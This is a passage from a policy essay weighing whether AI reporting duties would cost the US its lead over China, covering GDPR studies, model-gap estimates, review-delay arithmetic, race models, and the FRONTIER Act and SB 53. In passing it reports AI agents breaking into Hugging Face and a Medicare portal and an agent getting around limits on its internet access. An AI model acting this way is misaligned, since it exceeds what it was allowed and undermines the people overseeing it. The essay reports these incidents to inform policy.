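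This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of apps. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the law reduced new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that their number also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But the fall on both stores began before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app market was maturing. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison, since the law covers anyone who processes the data of people in the EU.

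They also surveyed 650 German app developers, which gives more direct evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures leave out developers who had gone out of business.

However, the GDPR restricts conduct as well as requiring records. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* explains that developers have to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising. Advertising brought in just over two-thirds of app revenue between 2016 and 2019, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on it said their revenue had fallen. Some apps might therefore have disappeared even if the paperwork had cost nothing. But 85% of developers also complained of administrative burdens, so the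 restrictions probably weren't the only problem. None of these studies shows how much damage the law would have done if it had required only records.

### When regulation helps innovation

Regulation can also create demand for new products. Liad Wagman, who co-wrote the GDPR investment studies, told AdExchanger that European start-ups working on privacy and security received 50% more investments per month after the law's announcement. The increase was too small to offset the decline elsewhere.

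In 1995, the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued more broadly that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better ways of working, and that the savings can partly offset the cost of compliance or even exceed it. For example, a factory that has to reduce its waste might discover that it was throwing away valuable material. This argument is now known as the Porter hypothesis.

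*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology. This supports the claim that regulation leads to some useful inventions. It doesn't show that companies usually gain more from those inventions than compliance costs them, which is much harder to believe, and an increase in clean inventions could come partly at the expense of other research.

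Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed regulation often helps technological progress, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also benefited from government subsidies, so their success can't be credited to the standards alone. More importantly, an emissions limit is a control. It creates a market for cleaner cars by making dirty ones harder to sell, whereas a duty to report emissions would leave the dirty cars on sale.

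The US Toxics Release Inventory is closer to a pure reporting duty. Since the late 1980s it has required many industrial plants to publish how much of each listed chemical they release, without limiting the amount. Reported releases fell substantially afterwards, and supporters of disclosure often cite this as proof that publicity can change behaviour. But companies estimated their own releases, and other environmental rules were changing too. The Inventory is still better evidence for the benefits of reporting than for its effect on innovation, because a fall in pollution is little guide to whether companies invented more or less.

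Reporting could similarly encourage research into AI safety. If developers had to publish how often their safeguards fail, customers could compare failure rates, and a company with better safeguards might win business. For now this is a plausible guess. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is an example of safety work done under government pressure, but that pressure came from a control rather than a reporting requirement.

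### What carries over to frontier AI

The table compares the cases with California's SB 53 on four points that affect how far their results apply to frontier AI.

| Case | Who sees the information | What the duty does | Companies covered | How fast products change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European company accounts | Everyone, including rivals | Informs | Above size thresholds, many of them still small | Slowly in many industries |
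| French labour rules | Not a disclosure duty | Imposes workplace duties | 50 or more employees | Varies by industry |
| GDPR | Mostly users and regulators | Restricts the use of data and requires records | All sizes | Quickly, for apps |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Everyone | Informs | Industrial plants above size limits | Slowly in many industries |
| SB 53 | Everyone for some reports, officials for others | Mostly informs | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Within months |

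The harm that Breuer and colleagues found depends on rivals being able to read the reports. A confidential summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services could have the same effect only if it leaked. Rivals can read SB 53's public documents, but these mainly describe dangers and precautions, and developers can redact trade secrets. The nearest equivalent to a published profit margin would be a public statement that an expensive new training method had worked. Rivals could then copy the method without risking their own money to test it. A law that required developers to publish such results could well discourage research.

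The results for total spending are less reassuring for AI than for the industries studied. In Europe, companies that read their rivals' accounts spent more on innovation, which offset the cuts by others in the same industry and country. The average company in the study made only about 2% of its sales abroad, so much of the benefit probably stayed in the same country. Frontier developers compete internationally. If an American developer published something commercially useful, a Chinese developer could read it too, and the American government would not see the Chinese developer's gain as making up for the American developer's loss. This is the best argument that the European results understate the problem, though it applies only to reports that contain something worth copying.

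In other ways the European results probably overstate the problem. The companies that suffered most were small ones with few local competitors, which could keep a profitable product secret as long as nobody saw their accounts. Frontier developers already have competitors who study every release and hire one another's staff, so those competitors are less likely to learn from a report which products are profitable. Frontier developers are also much larger. Breuer and colleagues counted any company with 250 or more employees as large, and found that large companies spent more on innovation in total when more of their industry had to report. But Europe's largest companies already had to publish their accounts, so they could benefit from other companies' disclosures without making new ones. The study therefore can't show what happens when a government imposes a new reporting duty on the largest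 companies in an industry.

The GDPR studies are a better guide to the effects of controls than to the effects of mandatory reporting. For example, a rule that stopped developers from using some kinds of training data would affect their products directly, as the GDPR affected advertising.

The speed of AI development could make reporting either more or less harmful. German companies had up to a year after the end of their financial year to publish their accounts. A frontier model may be out of date after a year, so a report published that late would give competitors little they could use. But SB 53's model documents are due by the day of release, when any secrets in them are most valuable. And because models go out of date quickly, any delay to a release takes up a larger share of the time in which the model can earn money.

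The French results are useful mainly for choosing thresholds. A developer with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid SB 53's duties for large developers, since its growth is worth far more than the cost of extra reports. A threshold based on computing power is easier to avoid, because a developer planning to use slightly more than 10²⁶ operations could stop just short and lose little. If developers behave like the French companies, such a threshold would discourage models just above it but have little effect on a company planning to go far beyond it.

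## Whether reporting would cost a country its lead

Even if reporting slows American developers a little, the competitiveness objection holds only if the delay shrinks the American lead over China and the smaller lead does more harm than the reported information does good.

People who believe both steps disagree about the size of the lead. On the day he called off the May signing, Trump said that the United States had "a very substantial lead on AI" and that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. David Sacks described a much smaller lead, in a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. He said the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Sacks's version makes the better argument, because a 30-day review would matter little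 to a country with a very substantial lead, while a month is between a ninth and a sixth of the lead he described.

Some people who want AI development to slow down accept part of this objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Some officials who shared Trump's aim of staying ahead still wanted reviews. According to Mitchell, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, wanted every developer to go through a safety review before releasing a model, much as drug companies do.

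A small lead would matter most if AI began to speed up AI research. Suppose AI doubles the pace of American developers' research seven months before it does the same for Chinese developers. In those seven months, the Americans would make as much progress as they previously would have made in 14. With a six-month lead, they would make only 12 months' worth, so losing one month of their lead would mean losing two months of progress. If AI multiplied the pace by five, they would lose five. Someone who expects this kind of speed-up has good reason to care about losing a single month.

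### How far behind China is

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. On its scale, every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a given task by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

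DeepSeek's own choice of tests made its model look only about two months behind, but the gap varies widely with the test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96% on one public mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model scored 44%. Private tests are usually more reliable because a developer may have trained its model on public ones, even by accident.

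In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model from Z.ai, and found it similar overall to an American model six months older. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports another estimate, from UK AISI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes one from the research group Epoch AI, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) includes one from Bloomberg Intelligence. In the table, an open model is one that anyone can download.

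| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with older American models | About 6 months overall, 4 at hacking |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Open models with the frontier, at hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models with closed ones | About 4 months |
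| Epoch AI, average over time | Chinese models with American ones | About 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best scores on one test, LiveBench | 3% |

None of these figures directly measures the American lead over China. People often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in because the best open models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

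The gap also depends on the task. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, reports that UK AISI found GLM-5.2 matched a model 4.3 months older on 70 narrow hacking tasks, but one almost seven months older on a simulated company network. The contrast is bigger for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites when it came out in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports.

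Government testers found Kimi K3 much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. On the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a test of 41 flaws in browser software, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so about 20 times. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the assessment to mean a gap of about six months, but the published assessment gives no figure in months.

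Analysts can estimate different gaps even from one set of scores on one test. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The Chinese model has passed the January model, which suggests a gap of nine months, but has not reached the July model, which suggests a gap of three months. A straight line between the two American scores crosses 110 in April, which suggests a gap of six months. The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines like this, but admits that they can hide a sudden change such as Kimi K3.

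Most estimates also date models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Bloomberg's 3% is the least useful figure for this argument because it doesn't show how long the difference would take to close.

By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the leading Chinese model 47, and that the gap could reach nine months. The index had recently changed its method in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models. Sacks's range of six to nine months is still a fair summary of the evidence on general ability.

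### What a 30-day review would do

Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every three months, and each model must then wait a month for review. The effect of that wait depends on whether the developer can work on the next model in the meantime.

| Model | Release without a review | Release if only the release waits | Release if work on the next model waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
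| 4th | Month 12 | Month 13 | Month 16 |
| 12th | Month 36 | Month 37 | Month 48 |

If only the release waits, every model comes out one month late. A seven-month lead in public releases would shrink to six months and stay there, assuming that Chinese developers carried on as before. If work on the next model also waits, the developer loses another month with every model, and the seven-month lead disappears with the seventh model, after 28 months.

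A real review would probably fall between these cases, because researchers would have to spend some time answering the testers' questions. If this slowed their work by 5%, a seven-month lead would last almost 12 years. A legislator who wants to protect the lead should therefore worry less about how long a review takes than about whether researchers have to stop work for it.

Most reporting duties would not delay a release. Of the leading proposals in Congress that the Associated Press listed in December, only continuous independent evaluation of frontier models is likely to cause a delay, and only if the law makes developers wait for the result before releasing a model.

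The table also assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down, but they learn a good deal from American models once those are public. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If American developers released their models a month later, Chinese developers would have to wait a month longer to learn from them. The public gap would stay at seven months if Chinese releases also slipped by a full month, and would fall to six if they didn't slip at all. Either way, Chinese developers would get no closer to the models that American companies already use internally.

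This also weakens the argument about AI research speeding up. That argument depends on when developers can use a model in their own research, and a developer waiting to release a model can usually keep using it internally. Banning internal use until testers had finished would do far more harm, because it could delay the research itself. A release delay could still slow research indirectly, since developers use sales revenue to buy chips. ChinaTalk expects delays to hurt American companies but doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the lost sales.

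Developers have already paused some training voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Unlike a release review, these pauses took time away from development, yet American models were still clearly ahead in November. This is weak evidence that short pauses are harmless, because the US government was also tightening China's access to chips. But the pauses do show that incidents can delay development too. If better reporting had helped OpenAI's leaders understand the warning signs that one of its teams noticed in May, the company might have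 avoided some of the delay.

### Chips and copying

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that policymakers should ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, talent and data, and how much from American technology.

ChinaTalk relies on an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. This alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past. The think tank estimates that Chinese companies make up about six and a half months of that through distillation, which means training a model on another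 model's answers. That leaves a gap of about six and a half months, close to what most tests find, although the evidence on distillation is thin.

Distillation can be very effective. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says its new defences have cut the data such companies collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects the companies to find ways around them.

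These defences might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. Employing 20 compliance staff would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue about 0.04%, less than a hundredth as much. Anthropic's willingness to accept the larger cost suggests that a large developer can bear a considerable expense without falling behind the frontier. But Anthropic expects the defences to hold back its Chinese competitors, which a reporting duty would not do.

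Export controls on chips probably affect the lead more than any reporting duty now under discussion. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai postponed some releases after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. On one measure of speed, Huawei's next AI chip will be a twenty-fifth as fast as Nvidia's. If tighter controls and better defences against distillation widened the gap from six months to nine, they would add three months to the lead, while a 30-day release review could take away about one. The controls are far from fully effective, however. Froman and McGuire note that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

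China has other strengths, but they may matter less. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that electricity is of limited use without advanced chips. She also cites research that tracked 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's spending in 2026 will be about an eighth of America's if analysts count only big technology companies' capital spending, but about a quarter if they count all AI-related spending, according to a Chinese think tank's report covered in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

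Reporting could help Chinese developers directly if spies stole the reports. The greatest danger would come from reports like those the Biden administration proposed in 2024, which would have put several developers' training plans and security measures in one office. A single break-in there could expose several companies, although spies can also target the developers themselves, which hold their models' weights as well as these secrets.

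### What China requires of its own developers

China has required reports from its AI developers for years, though people who raise this objection often assume that Chinese developers face no such burdens. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata.

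The assessments can be demanding. In 2024 guidance, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a model's answers have to be acceptable, and it has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. In practice, a company needs the authorities' acceptance before offering such a service to the Chinese public, so the system is a control as well as a reporting requirement.

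Chinese developers have stayed within six to nine months of the frontier under these rules, with far fewer chips. This is evidence against the claim that any duty before release would ruin a country's competitiveness. The rules may still have slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured how much closer they would be without them.

China's rules also have a different purpose from most American proposals, dealing largely with political content and social harms. A Chinese developer can therefore undergo extensive official checks without the authorities learning much about the dangers that concern American legislators. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. China exempts research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so an American duty to report on models in internal use would cover work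 that the Chinese rules leave out.

### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Reporting could also change how competitors behave. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

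The teams' choices depend on how much they dislike losing to each other, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's level of care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 0.4 of full care and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it took any more care, the other team could win by taking none. With an enmity of 0.5, the other team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly, so the leader can take 0.8 of full care, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

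This supports Amodei's view that a larger lead gives a country more room to be careful. But in the model, information can also increase the danger. Suppose the enmity is 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any abilities, even its own, each takes half of full care and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both abilities are public, teams take less care when they discover that the race is close. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

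Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied the same problem with a more general model of technology races between countries, in which more information can reduce the risk as well as increase it. For example, a country that has overestimated its rival might take more care once it learns the truth.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harm comes from information about competitors' capabilities. Rivals would learn little about these from confidential incident reports, whereas CAISI already publishes comparisons of American and Chinese AI models. If Armstrong and colleagues' model is right, those comparisons could intensify the race more than a developer's private report that its safeguards had failed. The model also assumes that every team already understands how its care affects the risk. Real developers don't understand this, so a report that shows why a system failed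 could lead them to take more care.

### Weighing the loss against the gain

A critic still has to show that the lost lead matters more than the facts reporting would provide. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead how large it would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer. Without one, critics could use the objection to defeat any reporting duty at any time. They could argue that a country with a small lead can't spare a month, and even if the lead is large, as Trump believed in May, somebody will still not want to risk it.

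The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives the most direct reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that giving up regulation to win the AI race makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and getting ahead makes a country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

On the first, he points out that the difference in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Like Bloomberg's 3%, this is a poor measure of the lead in time, and tests that measure the gap in months mostly show that the United States has stayed ahead. He is more convincing about particular abilities, which spread quickly. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step network attack in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, though in only one of ten attempts. The United States can therefore stay ahead overall and still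 lose its monopoly on a dangerous ability within a few months.

Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker. He claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the studies of the EU's data protection law found the opposite for technology start-ups. Supporters of regulation also argue that trusted standards help exports because foreign customers will prefer checked products. A hospital or a bank might well pay more for a tested model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, so American developers may be able to advertise that difference. But 80,000 Hours notes that Chinese models have become popular largely because people can download and adapt them for free. This suggests that many customers care more about price and control than about testing.

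The third assumption matters most for reporting. Abiri argues that racing without safeguards gives adversaries the same dangerous abilities. Reporting alone can't prevent this, but it can give a government early warning. If an American developer finds that its new model can break into a common type of hospital network, an open Chinese model may be able to do the same about six months later, and anyone who downloads that model can remove its safeguards. An early report would give officials most of those six months to help hospitals repair their systems. If the duty only required a report, the developer could still release its model on schedule, and the country would keep almost all of its lead.

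## Ways to get the facts at lower cost

Lawmakers can make reporting less burdensome by changing who has to file reports, who may read them and what happens to a developer afterwards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, uses most of these methods, and its text gives a fair idea of what evidence each one loses.

### Limiting duties to large developers

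Exempting small companies spares those that would spend the largest share of their revenue on compliance. Laws and proposals differ on which companies count as large.

| Law or proposal | Developers with the heavier duties |
|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; yearly revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Same computing test; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
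| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Same computing test; over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost over $100 million in computing; the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | At least 10²⁶ operations; at least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

Broadband Breakfast is the source for the Kill Switch Act's tests, and the last row is from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

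Suppose a start-up with $3 billion from investors trains a very powerful model and uses it only for its own research. It has no revenue, so it would avoid the heavier duties under SB 53 and both House bills. It would still have to report incidents under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but it would not have to send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Of the five tests, only the advocacy group's would cover the company.

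Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the law should regulate companies instead of models. They suggest applying it to companies that spend a large amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. They think computing power is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, partly because developers can improve a model after its main training run. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its weights. A start-up can also easily tell that it spends far less than $1 billion.

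A spending test could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by training on a larger model's answers. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness but lacks some of the benefits of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because its financial tests apply only to developers that have already passed 10²⁶ operations. A rich company that stopped just short of that number would have no obligations under the bill. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if more efficient training let models fall below them, only Congress could bring those models back under the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the regulator adjust the computing threshold and eventually replace it with a measure of ability.

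### Confidential reports with a public summary

Confidential reporting protects trade secrets and can give officials more information than they get now. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a public document keeps the full version itself, but the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could check whether the redactions were justified. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use would be confidential. Congress and the president would get an anonymised incident summary each year.

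Anonymity is hard to preserve in such a small industry. If five companies report three incidents in a year, any useful detail will probably identify the company, and without detail Congress will learn little more than the number of incidents. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive copies of the reports, and each office that accepted them would be another place a spy could steal them from. The bill expressly exempts outside assessments from freedom of information requests, but not incident reports, which would be covered only by the general exemptions, if at all.

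Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes confidential quarterly filings on how far developers have automated their own research, with an extra filing within four business days of any material change. The filings would rely on figures an examiner could audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that a human checks. The public would get summaries of only the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, which is one of the four kinds in the filings.

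### A short report first

In the days after an incident, the engineers who understand it are usually busy stopping it. A short notice takes less of their time, and the company doesn't have to guess at causes in a document that a plaintiff may later read. SB 53 already uses short notices. The FRONTIER Act would require a first report within 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and would let the developer amend it.

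Neither sets a deadline for the fuller version, so the government could be left with only the date and a paragraph. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity avoids this by requiring a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. In the Hugging Face case, officials could have learned from a first notice that OpenAI's agents had broken in. The reasons, which were more useful for writing rules, took weeks to establish.

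### Protection for those who report in good faith

Fear of punishment is probably the most damaging burden for an incident reporting system, because it discourages people from reporting. Aviation has the best-known remedy. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines.

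The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of pilots' errors in 1975, but it also punished pilots for them. In 1976 it gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can describe the event to NASA, whose analysts may phone for details and then remove the names. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

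The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified. The FAA will not waive the penalty for anyone it has found in violation in the previous five years, and the protection does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, compared with a few hundred a month at the start. Immunity doesn't explain all of the increase, because filing has become easier and many airlines now forward reports from their own schemes. An earlier FAA experiment is better evidence that immunity increases reporting. In 1968 the agency promised not to punish pilots who reported near-collisions, and reports rose sharply, then fell after it withdrew the promise. However, voluntary reports don't measure how common an error is, since a rise may mean that people are making more errors or that they are more willing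 to report them.

The FRONTIER Act does almost the opposite of what the FAA did in 1976. The Under Secretary would both receive incident reports and write the rules, and state attorneys general would receive copies of the reports and could sue. The bill excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes in the document published with a model, but does not bar the use of incident reports in enforcement cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation would bar the government from penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone and would protect companies that correct their own errors, but it would not excuse the disclosed conduct.

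Aviation's rules would also need changing to suit AI. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met a ten-day limit only if it had discovered the intrusion on the last day of August. Breaking into a government portal may be a crime, so a system that excluded every possible crime could exclude the events officials most want to hear about, unless it treated an agent's unplanned intrusion as an accident by the developer. That would be lenient toward a company that had ignored earlier warnings, so the protection should probably depend on whether the developer was monitoring its agents properly.

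The FRONTIER Act would give its broadest immunity to licensed outside assessors, shielding them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. This may help create a market for assessors, but it weakens their reason to be careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow limited protection only while government examiners were checking the same things.

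### One report for several laws

A developer could satisfy several authorities with one report if each agreed to accept it. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers can follow instead of the state's, provided the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would report once to the Commerce Department, and participating states would get copies. OpenAI wants common standards so that one audit can serve several jurisdictions.

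Filing one shared report spares the developer from checking each event against several definitions. This approach loses little evidence if the report meets the strictest standard, but it can lose a lot if the report meets only the weakest. Each authority also has to trust the others to promptly share what they receive, because a federal office that held a report for a month would leave every state uninformed.

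### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a duty that may have become useless. It also partly addresses David Sacks's fear that a modest scheme will grow, because Congress would have to vote to keep it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes ending its whole regime after nine years unless Congress renews it, with reviews beforehand. Nine years is a long time in AI, so the reviews would probably matter more than the vote.

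A useful law could lapse because Congress is busy or deadlocked. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, expired on 30 September 2025 and was not renewed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. A similar gap would interrupt a series of quarterly figures and leave companies unsure whether they were still protected.

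The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on emergency controls, though not on its reporting duties. A provisional order to suspend or restrict a model would lapse within 45 days, and a final order within 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use export law for that purpose, as it did with Fable 5. This should reassure developers who worry about what officials will do with their reports.

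### Preemption: a federal ceiling or a federal floor

The burden argument is now strongest in the debate over state laws. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* (2026) quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the country fall behind China. Only three states have frontier safety laws so far, but the number could grow. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

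Attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt through a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The administration then tried without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump ordered the attorney general in December 2025 to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July 2026 on a statement that federal rules already override some of them. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

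Political pressure has worked better. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier safety bill by Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers later signed a letter against Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

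The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, covers fewer subjects but has no time limit on preemption. States could not adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

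The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's preemption clause. But California could argue that duties already in force are not "new", and a court would have to decide. The bill also appears to leave a gap of some months when developers might not have to report incidents to anyone. The clause has no delayed start, while the federal government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks.

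Once the federal system was running, a ceiling on state requirements would remove little of the evidence that states now collect. The federal duties are stricter than California's in several ways, including a requirement that developers report losing control of a model or its weights even if nobody is hurt. The loss would come later, if a new danger appeared and states could not require reports about it.

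On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. It would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The table is based on the assumptions that her version keeps the July bill's other terms and that courts interpret the July clause as her office does.

| State rule | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
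|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Displaced | Displaced by the 72-hour federal deadline |
| A future 24-hour deadline for the same incidents | Barred | Allowed |
| A future duty to report near-misses | Barred | Allowed if a court finds it more protective |
| Illinois's audits from 2028 | Displaced | Kept only if stricter than federal audits |
| Child protection plans for chatbots, as in Utah's HB 286 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

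A federal floor would leave more protective state laws in force, so it would remove less duplicate work than a ceiling. AI developers would have to compare state and federal law provision by provision, and somebody would have to decide which is more protective. Suppose a state requires reports of incidents and near-misses within 15 days, while the federal law covers only actual incidents but requires reports within 72 hours. The choice is hard because the state law covers more events but the federal deadline is shorter. Hospitals already have to make such comparisons because federal health privacy law keeps more stringent state provisions.

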